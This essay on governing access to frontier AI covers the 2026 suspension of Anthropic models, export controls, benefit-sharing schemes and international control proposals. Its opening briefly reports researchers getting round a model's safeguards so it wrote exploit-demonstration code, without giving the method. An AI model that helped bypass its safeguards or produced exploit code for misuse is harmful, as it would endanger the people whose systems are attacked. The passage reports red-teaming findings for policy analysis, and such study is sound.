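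The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that their method made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The company says that it then gave the same task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order kept from foreigners a capability they could get from a Chinese company. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, since a method for getting round the safeguards works just as well for an American criminal.

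Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's statement of 30 June said that the company had restored Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations and was still discussing other partners, both American and foreign, with the government. This contradicts Abdillahi's account that access returned for everyone at once. On 1 July Anthropic added that access to both models "is now restored", but it named no further group of users and gave no date for the foreign partners' return. The public had never had access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models,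 cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it again limited the model to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

### Trusted partners and restricted functions

While the suspension was in force, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France. Stan (2026) reports in *China pitches free AI for the developing world* that they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, and also describes the more open cooperation that China was offering at the time. Chatham House expects a trusted-partner scheme to make other countries more afraid of falling behind in cybersecurity.

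In June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. With GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted particular functions instead of the whole model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. Astra therefore comes in a stronger and a weaker version, as Netscape's browser did under the encryption rules. Those rules divided customers by country, whereas OpenAI vets the users who get the stronger version.

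China's government has proposed controls of its own. On 16 October its ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 technologies that would need a licence. The banned exports would include AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A developer would need a licence to export the weights and core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests:

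- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's ten best on some measure such as performance or use.

By late October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four Chinese models had passed the second threshold. The parameter test is well suited to Chinese models because a shortage of chips encourages developers to build very large models that use only a small part of their network for each task. Counting operations alone would make such models look weaker than they are.

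China's draft AI export controls exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Installing a covered model on foreign servers would count as an export, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some online services would fall outside the controls. Foreign customers might therefore be able to use a Chinese model online even if they could no longer obtain a copy, which would make them easier to cut off. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day it appeared.

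Chinese developers began holding back some capabilities before the rules were final. The Bloomberg reporters Luz Ding and Mark Anderson found in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had recently released models with weaker offensive hacking abilities. Alibaba also did not release the weights of its latest Qwen model, although its earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. The government's draft rules were probably one reason, and embarrassment may have been another, since the security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

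### Time for defenders to repair flaws

If a developer releases a strong hacking model to everyone at once, attackers can exploit the flaws it finds before defenders repair them. Suppose the model can find 10,000 flaws and defenders repair 100 a day. With a simultaneous release, repairs take 100 days and the average flaw stays open to attackers for 50 days, for a total of 500,000 flaw-days of exposure. If defenders get the model 60 days early, only 4,000 flaws remain at release, and they stay open for 20 days on average. Total exposure falls by 84%, to 80,000 flaw-days. In general, if repairs take T days, a head start of h days leaves a fraction (1 − h/T)² of the exposure, so a head start can prevent most of the exposure even if it is too short for defenders to repair every flaw.

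Project Glasswing's partners found 10,000 flaws by Anthropic's count, which suggests that the benefit is real. But finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The head start also cannot last long, because open-weight models have been only months behind. In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand similarly warned businesses that AI would transform hacking within months, The Decoder reported.

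People outside the Glasswing programme get some of the benefit. When a partner repairs a browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. But if a ministry in Kenya has written its own tax software, nobody in the programme is likely to examine it. The ministry's defenders can't start using the model to find flaws until its public release, when attackers get it too.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

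Bostrom made a more general argument for restricting dangerous capabilities in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. This turned out to be impossible, but nobody knew that until scientists had worked out how nuclear explosions happen.

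According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. Bostrom attributes this danger to three features of today's world: states cannot reliably stop people who plot in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation, and among billions of people there are always some who would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

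The risk of misuse grows with the number of users. If each holder of a capability has a probability p of misusing it in a given year, and n holders act independently, the chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 5% with 50 holders, as in the first stage of Glasswing, and 18% with 200. With 10,000, misuse is almost certain. Vetting lowers the risk by reducing n and by selecting holders with a lower p.

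This argument supports tight restrictions only if a single misuse would be catastrophic. Most cyberattacks are not, and wider access also equips more defenders. Nobody has shown that today's models would let one person bring down a country's power grid or banks. The argument is therefore a stronger case for preparing to restrict access than for any particular restriction in 2026.

Bostrom describes another kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful states have both the means and a strong incentive to strike first. Selective access does not reduce that danger and could increase it by leaving the strongest states with capabilities that nobody else has. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos in operations against American adversaries. If the reports are correct, an organisation with privileged access is using the model to attack countries whose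 defenders lack it.

Bostrom considers two remedies: stronger global governance and far more effective policing, which could require mass surveillance. He acknowledges that a tyrant could abuse such powers. When one government decides who may use a model, it does some of this policing without any shared global governance.

### Dependence without appeal

Abdillahi's main objection to the June order is that a foreign government could take away a technology with no warning and no chance to appeal. The suspension did little harm because the models were only days old and few institutions had come to depend on them. It would do more harm to a hospital or tax office that had built its work around one of them. Such users would be dominated in Pettit's sense even if the government never used the power again.

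The January chip rule cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the US government impose such controls without first publishing a proposal or asking for comments. This makes it hard for anyone to object in advance. Anthropic argued that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Foreign users have even less protection than Anthropic, which could at least negotiate with officials. Anthropic also chooses Glasswing's partners itself, and no statute gives rejected applicants a right to appeal.

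Chatham House adds two practical objections. A restriction imposed just before release does not slow development. The developer and its government still have the model, so the restriction only widens the gap between them and everyone else. Excluding allied governments' AI safety institutes also leaves fewer independent experts able to test the model or prepare for a shared emergency.

Security reasons can also conceal commercial ones. The American government takes 25% of the proceeds of H200 sales to China (Loveless, 2026, *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*). The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). In the five countries added in November, recipients with American headquarters need no licence, though they must report monthly (Katten, 2026, *Commerce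 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption has a security reason, because Washington can supervise American companies more closely, but it also gives them an advantage over local competitors.

An opinion article in Business Standard argues that most past trade restrictions in the name of security were really protectionism. It also says the June order may have been a way to pressure Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. But it treats China's change of direction as a sign that the fears about AI may be genuine, since cheap, open models had helped China extend its economic influence.

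The Chinese draft contains evidence for both motives. A ban on exporting tools that attack infrastructure fits the ministry's stated worry about misuse. But twelve of the draft's entries concern solar technology, and methods for making solar panels are no use in a cyberattack. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a collection of technologies whose production China dominates, which gives it leverage over other countries. A restriction is easier to defend on security grounds if it applies only to the dangerous function, binds domestic users who pose the same risk, and ends when the danger has passed. The June order met only the last of these conditions.

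### What outsiders can do

Abdillahi examines four options for African states, which have little computing infrastructure of their own.

| Option | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Require foreign companies to run their models on local servers | Less reliance on distant data centres, and better local data for adapting models | American export law can still reach an American company's servers abroad, and the expense may keep some services out |
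| Buy from Chinese suppliers too | A second source, often cheaper | Censorship, past allegations of secret access for the supplier, and dependence on another foreign government |
| Build African models and data centres | Independence in the long run | Five to ten years of work |
| Negotiate as a bloc through the African Union or regional bodies | A voice in decisions about access now | Slow institutions, and governments tempted to make their own deals |

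Abdillahi considers collective negotiation the most urgent option, because access decisions are being made now and the other remedies take years. The case of encryption controls partly supports her, since Europe gained early relief by acting together. States have more leverage as a group. Suppose a government values suspending foreign access at 5 and each African state's business at 0.2. One state that threatens to buy elsewhere puts only 0.2 at risk, but 54 states acting together put 10.8 at risk, which is more than the suspension is worth. The threat is credible only if the states have a second supplier to turn to, as the users of foreign encryption software did. China's draft makes that second supplier less dependable than it was when she wrote.

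Open-weight models offer an immediate but partial remedy, since nobody can cut off a downloaded copy. A health ministry that relies on one must accept being some months behind the leading models, and must maintain the system and its safeguards itself. It also still needs chips, which may require an American licence. If other developers withhold their weights, as Alibaba has decided to do with Qwen, the downloaded models will fall further behind each year.

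Richer countries without leading AI companies, often called middle powers, have more to bargain with, such as Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory chips. Chatham House recommends that middle powers pool their resources, build AI together and prepare for shared emergencies. Withholding machines or memory chips would give them leverage over the United States, but it would also hurt their exporters, and many of these countries rely on the United States for defence.

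## Sharing benefits in exchange for restraint

Benefit sharing compensates a country for accepting limits on a powerful technology. The country can receive the technology's inputs, its use or some of the profits from it. These benefits can help where punishment is too weak, because a state loses them if others catch it breaking the rule. In the compliance condition, g ≤ p(b + s), they raise b. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating (g), others have an even chance of catching it (p = 0.5), and the worst punishment they can impose is 8 (s). Without shared benefits, its expected loss is 4, so it cheats. If it also receives benefits worth 12 that would stop once it was caught (b), its expected loss rises to 10, which is just enough to make it comply.

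Only benefits that the giver can stop count towards b. If half of the package is training and software that the recipient would keep, the whole package has to be worth 24. If the recipient would keep everything, no package is large enough. If the recipient distrusts the giver and sees a one-in-four chance that the benefits will stop whatever the recipient does, the benefits that the giver can stop have to be worth 16 instead of 12.

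Two aims of benefit sharing, securing restraint and making recipients more independent, therefore conflict. The giver's power to withdraw a benefit helps to secure restraint, but it also leaves the recipient open to domination. A benefit that nobody can withdraw makes the recipient more independent but secures no restraint after delivery. Neither kind does much to restrain the leading states, which supply the benefits and would lose few of them by cheating.

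### Resources, access and money

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides AI benefit sharing into three forms: the resources needed to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. The table breaks these down further because the independence a recipient gains varies a lot within each form.

| What a country receives | What it can do | What it keeps if the giver stops |
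|---|---|---|
| Trained engineers, data, published methods | Adapt models, or build its own if it also has chips | All of it, unless the engineers emigrate |
| Chips | Train and run models of its choice | The chips, though they age and may contain remote controls |
| Cloud computing | Train and run models within the provider's rules | Whatever it has built and saved elsewhere |
| Use of a model online | Apply the model | Nothing |
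| A downloadable model | Run and modify it | The model, but no newer versions |
| Cash | Buy anything on sale | The money already paid |
| Shares in AI companies | Collect dividends and perhaps vote | The shares, unless a foreign government freezes them |

Development resources can give a country the most independence, but they are of little use separately. A government needs data, chips and engineers to train a large model. Skilled people also leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. To share computing power, governments could build a common pool, as European countries did with physics equipment at CERN, or subsidise cloud services. Donors may well prefer cloud subsidies because they can adjust or end them at any time.

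Access is easier to share because AI companies want more users anyway. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, though some customers in rich countries would disguise their location to get the lower price.

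Money is the most flexible form of benefit, since a government can spend it on AI or on clean water. But it cannot buy chips that exporters are forbidden to sell, so a country may become richer from AI without gaining any say over it.

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues identify five difficulties that affect all three forms. Markets may spread AI without help. The scheme may be unworkable because it requires companies and governments to act against their interests. Sharing may spread dangerous capabilities. Leading states may refuse to share what they consider strategic. They may also use the benefits to coerce the countries that receive them.

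The record of foreign aid suggests that rich countries would share too little. The United Nations has long asked them to give 0.7% of national income, and in 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded that. Even a generous offer of AI would miss many people, because about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues would therefore start by providing cables, electricity and devices, along with specialised AI for health or farming, which is less dangerous than a general-purpose model.

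Sharing benefits can ease a race or intensify it. A state that expects a portion of the gains loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. But transferring technology can also bring a lagging state close enough to the front that it joins a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Money reassures a lagging state and helps it catch up less directly than technology does, which is an argument for sharing proceeds with potential rivals and technology only with partners.

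If benefits depend on compliance, a country with no prospect of building frontier AI has no restraint to offer in return. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year because North Korea could make plutonium. Poor countries without such a programme got no comparable offer. North Korea froze its plutonium plants for eight years but secretly worked on enriching uranium. The oil often came late, nobody finished the reactors, and the deal collapsed in 2002. A scheme that pays only for restraint would send most of its money to the states that look most threatening, so helping the poorest countries needs a separate justification, such as fairness.

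### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company may find it easier to make this promise before it has the money. The amount it owes depends on its profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with an income tax, each successive bracket has a higher rate.

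The brackets are only illustrative. The table applies them to a company whose profits equal 2% of GWP, assuming GWP is $100 trillion.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,000 billion | $209 billion |

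The company would pay 0.209% of gross world product, or about 10.5% of its profits. That is roughly what all the rich countries together spent on foreign aid in 2024, but split equally among everyone in the world, it would come to about $26 per person a year.

The promise costs little to make because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning 5 trillion dollars a year by 2060, when it would owe 488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost of the commitment was about 650 million dollars in 2019, not much more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away in cash. They argue that American courts would allow the commitment, because judges assess a company's decision by what its managers could expect at the time. Courts treat stock options the same way, although these can turn out to be worth billions.

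The weakness of the clause is that the company would have a strong incentive to escape it once the profits arrive. It could move them to a subsidiary that never signed, or refuse to pay and fight in court. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that careful drafting could solve only part of this problem. A company earning 2% of world output would also have great influence over the government whose courts had to enforce the contract.

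Another objection is that democratic governments should tax such profits and decide how to spend them. But a single company can adopt the clause without waiting for a parliament, and the money can go abroad, whereas most tax revenue stays at home. Neither advantage helps much if no company signs. And because people receive the money whether or not their governments have accepted any limits, the clause adds nothing to b. It could still reduce the temptation to race, because losing would be less bad.

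### OpenAI's promise to humanity

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to use its influence over artificial general intelligence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". For some years the company's structure partly supported this promise by capping investors' returns at a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit organisation in charge. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap partly as a way to share the benefits with society.

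OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the shares. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got 27%, worth about 135 billion dollars, and access to OpenAI's technology, including any artificial general intelligence, until 2032. The percentages have probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised another 122 billion dollars from investors in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

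The change could leave humanity better or worse off, depending on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old rules capped payments to investors and employees at a total of 1 trillion dollars. If the company eventually pays out 1 trillion, the non-profit gets 260 billion under the new structure, where it would have got nothing under the old one. If the company pays out 10 trillion, the non-profit gets 2.6 trillion instead of 9 trillion. The new structure is better for the non-profit up to a total payout of about 1.35 trillion and worse above it. It therefore removes most of the protection in the case the Charter was written for, in which one company earns a large part of the world's income. The non-profit also has rights to further shares, which could narrow the gap.

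The Foundation has so far given away a small part of its wealth. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports holdings of 167 billion dollars at the end of 2025 and grants of about 41 million that year, or about 25 cents per thousand dollars. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received those shares only in October and cannot easily sell them all. Its giving has also grown. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, it approved 1 billion dollars in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

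Nobody outside the United States has any right to this money or a vote on how the Foundation spends it. The promise can also change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentions safety. The Foundation's control over the company is a safeguard against investors, but it does not give power to anyone else.

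### Chips for Peace

The Windfall Clause and the OpenAI Foundation would benefit people without requiring anything of them in return. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain between states with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes. Those that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in poorer regions. All members would cooperate to keep non-members from obtaining dangerous AI, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

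The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting members with AI developed less carefully. Poorer members could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. This threat is serious because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

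Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the plan would put every member's frontier developers under the same safety standards, but its penalty, expulsion, would fall much less equally. If expelled, Kenya would lose its access to frontier AI, but the United States could hardly be expelled from a system that depends on American chip designs and cloud companies. O'Keefe wants procedures to check the "unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but does not specify them. He also expects governments to find it harder to regulate AI that they develop themselves, such as military AI, than AI from private companies.

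O'Keefe warns that a recipient might leave the agreement and take shared chips and model weights with it. He therefore wants benefits that strengthen recipients but would not help them after a defection. These requirements conflict, as the table of benefits shows. A defecting recipient can't take hosted models or cloud computing with it because it never possesses them, but this also makes it dependent on the provider. O'Keefe's proposal to let recipients design the benefits themselves would partly address this, since they could at least decide which kinds of dependence to accept.

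### What nuclear aid achieved

The name "Chips for Peace" recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which led to the founding of the IAEA four years later. The agency's technical cooperation programme now helps about 150 countries, mostly with medicine, farming and water supplies. In the 1990s, for example, it helped wipe out the tsetse fly on Zanzibar's main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

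The IAEA's aid programme does good, but it is a weak reward for restraint. Members pay for inspections through compulsory dues, whereas contributions to the aid fund are voluntary, with a target of roughly 90 million euros a year in the early 2020s. Countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as Pakistan, also receive the aid, so it gives them no reason to join. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba had together received more than 55 million dollars in aid between 1997 and 2007. The IAEA's board suspended 22 projects in Iran in 2007, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

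Civilian aid can also help a country build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada then ended its nuclear assistance, but India kept the reactor.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann investigated whether such cases were typical. He coded more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and allowed for other influences on proliferation. Countries with more agreements were later more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the IAEA's own aid since the early 1970s and found that states which received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the processes for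 making and reusing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

These correlations do not prove that the aid caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help first, and researchers cannot measure secret intentions in their data. The number of agreements is also a rough measure of help, since some agreements produced few deliveries. Very few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so a handful of cases can decide the result.

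Nicholas Miller found instead, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. A power programme gives a country skills useful for building a bomb, but it also draws attention that makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. It makes sanctions more painful too, because the reactors often need foreign fuel and parts. These last two effects raise p and b in the compliance condition.

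The findings are consistent if the kind of aid matters more than the amount. A country that receives help with the nuclear fuel cycle can continue alone, while one that receives a power station running on imported fuel still depends on its suppliers. If AI is similar, teaching a country to train frontier models would do more for its independence than supplying it with a hosted model, but would also carry a greater risk of proliferation.

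### The seabed and the Moon

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed to be the common heritage of mankind and set detailed rules for sharing them. A company that wanted to mine had to identify two sites of equal value. The International Seabed Authority would reserve one of them for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise. Miners also had to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms if it could not buy such technology elsewhere, and the Authority could limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

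President Reagan refused to sign the convention, and most other industrial countries did not ratify it. By late 1993 it had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but hardly any came from states able to mine the deep sea. Negotiators therefore rewrote the rules in 1994. They dropped the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the requirement that governments finance the Enterprise. They also guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined, and let groups of states with particular interests block the council's decisions. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

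The countries with the technology thus got most of what they wanted by staying out. Developing countries kept the reserved sites, but when Nauru sponsored exploration of one, a Canadian firm owned the company doing the work. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under an American law, outside the Authority's control. By then nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially, so there were no profits to share.

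The Moon Agreement of 1979 had even less effect. Its parties promised to negotiate a system for sharing lunar resources once mining was about to become feasible. The agreement has fewer than twenty parties, none of which has sent people into space on its own rockets. A 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract in space, and more than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles that allows such extraction.

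Governments negotiated both agreements long before there was anything to divide, which in theory should have made generosity easier. But the United States and its allies already knew who was likely to mine first, and valued their future profits accordingly. The Windfall Clause also relies on early commitment, and AI companies may still be unsure enough about which of them will win to accept such a clause. Governments of countries without a frontier developer are in a weaker position because they already know they are unlikely to be the ones paying.

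### Virus samples and vaccines

Poorer countries have bargained more successfully when they had something rich countries needed. Vaccine makers rely on influenza samples that laboratories around the world send to the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2007 Indonesia, where bird flu was killing people, stopped sending them. An Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford.

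In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework that links access to influenza virus samples with the sharing of benefits. Manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts to supply the WHO with part of their vaccine production in a pandemic, which should give it about a tenth of the total. There has been no influenza pandemic since then, so we don't know whether the manufacturers would deliver.

The framework did not cover Covid-19, but the pandemic showed how a promise to share can fail when goods are scarce. COVAX, a scheme run by the WHO and its partners, aimed to deliver two billion vaccine doses in 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, where COVAX's largest supplier made its vaccine, held back exports when its own epidemic worsened. A government that had promised to share computing power might also withhold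 it in a crisis.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the exchange to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it free. But governments left the detailed rules to an annex, which they planned to put before the assembly in May 2026. No country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. The United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026.

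Indonesia's tactic of withholding virus samples would be hard to copy with AI. Developers need foreign minerals, data and customers, but few countries can withhold something as hard to replace as samples of a new virus. Those that can, such as the Netherlands with its chip-making machines, are mostly rich.

### Chinese, American and UN offers

China and the United States both offer AI to other countries, mainly to win partners and customers. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries build AI capabilities. An earlier Chinese initiative, which Dennis and colleagues describe, names "shared benefits" as a fundamental principle. Downloadable models have been the most useful part of China's offer for countries that want independence, though China's draft export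 controls may limit future ones.

The American programme began with an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to sell complete packages of chips, models, security and applications abroad, with government loans and guarantees. Its stated aims are to extend American leadership and to reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology, though buyers would then depend on American technology.

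CNAS (2025), an American think tank, openly recommended offering other countries useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning their wish to own the computers that could train leading models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another American think tank, advised using chips as leverage in deals with states that lean towards neither side. Such offers aim to make countries content without independent power, but they can still help the recipients. A hospital, for example, may gain more from a good diagnostic tool than from a share in a national supercomputer.

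The United Nations has less to offer and fewer strategic interests of its own. In February 2026 António Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing. That is about 0.4% of what the five biggest American builders of data centres planned to spend in the same year. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions, as the IAEA's technical aid does.

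None of the three offers rewards countries for accepting limits on frontier AI. The American conditions mostly concern security and the choice of supplier. Recipients still gain from the competition, because a country with a second offer is harder to coerce.

### Whether markets are enough

Companies have spread AI quickly without any treaty. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and the leading chatbots were available in most of the world. Prices were falling fast. People can benefit from AI without owning a data centre, just as farmers can check the weather forecast without owning a satellite.

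This is a good argument against subsidising things that companies would sell cheaply anyway, but it is weaker for people with little money or no internet connection. Dennis and colleagues calculate that moderate use of a leading model through its developer's interface cost about 18 dollars a month at the start of 2025, which was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Paying customers can also lose access, as they did along with everyone else in the suspension of June 2026.

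Whether an offer is generous also depends on what the country could buy on an open market, because a government can create a benefit by first taking something away. Suppose a country could buy chips worth 10 to it on an open market. Export controls reduce that value to 4, and an agreement with the exporter then raises it to 9. The exporter can say that the agreement is worth 5, but the country is 1 worse off than it would be without controls, and has accepted conditions as well. Dennis and colleagues warn of this tactic. The AI Diffusion Rule would have come close to it by limiting most countries' chip purchases and then doubling the allowance of those that accepted American terms.

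### Whether gifts create dependence

The objection that gifts create dependence is correct for anything the giver supplies continuously, and a threat to cut off the supply works because of that dependence. Downloaded models, a second supplier and trained local staff all make the recipient less dependent, but they also weaken its incentive to comply, so a giver that wants restraint will resist them.

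A compromise is to take the power to withdraw benefits away from individual donors. Donors could pay several years' money into a fund in advance, and a board on which both donors and recipients voted could suspend payments only after inspectors had confirmed a violation. The benefits would still count towards b, but no donor could stop them over an unrelated quarrel. This would be much easier to arrange for money than for hosted models or cloud computing, which the data centre's owner still controls.

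## Joint control of the strongest AI systems

Sharing a technology's benefits still leaves its owner in control. A more ambitious remedy is to give several parties joint control of the strongest capabilities, so that no state or company can use them alone. Proposals for AI range from a single world laboratory to chips that operate only under rules signed by several governments. Governments tried to negotiate joint control of atomic energy in 1946 and met many of the same difficulties that the AI proposals face.

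### The Baruch Plan

Consultants to the State Department, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the first version of the American offer to give up the nuclear monopoly. They thought inspection alone would fail because, if every government ran its own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to guess each plant's purpose and would know less about it than the people running it. They therefore divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. The dangerous ones, including uranium mining, would belong to an international Atomic Development Authority, while governments could still operate research reactors and use medical isotopes under its licence.

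This division would have made cheating easier to recognise, because a government that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules whatever it wanted the uranium for. The Authority would also have spread its plants among many countries, so if one government had seized the plants on its territory, the others would have been warned and would have had plants on theirs. The scheme relied partly on the hope that the Authority could alter nuclear fuel so that it would run a power station but could not be used in a bomb. Scientists soon conceded that this would only slow a bomb-maker down.

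Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed that the United States give up its bombs only after controls were in place. He also wanted to remove the veto over punishment for violations, so that punishment would be swift and certain. Five days after his speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying all stocks of atomic bombs within three months, before setting up controls.

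The Soviet Union had a serious reason to want its veto. Abolishing the veto was formally an equal rule, but the United States could expect to win the votes. When the UN's twelve-member atomic energy commission voted on the plan on 30 December 1946, ten members supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An Authority that decided by majority would probably have had a similar balance, and it would have controlled how much nuclear power the Soviet economy could have.

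Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the United States exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". They also conclude that secrecy probably did harm, and that governments muddled through more than they followed a grand strategy.

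One of the obstacles to joint control in 1946 is smaller for AI, because the United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres. Neither would have to surrender a monopoly before the other gave up anything. Another obstacle is larger, because private companies own most of the American facilities and already sell their output to millions of customers.

### One laboratory for the world

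*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium would be the only institution legally allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block every other training run above a set size (the suggested limit is 10^24 operations) and would deny AI chips to countries that did not join. The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build versions that are safe by design, and increase their abilities only if it succeeded.

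Every member state would share in the consortium's products, which Hausenloy and colleagues expect to start with scientific and medical discoveries. The consortium's staff would work in separate compartments, on computers with no internet connection, and it would vet its research before showing it even to scientists from member states. The three researchers want broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced work. They suggest a neutral site such as Singapore, or a network of fewer than ten laboratories if a single site proved too stifling.

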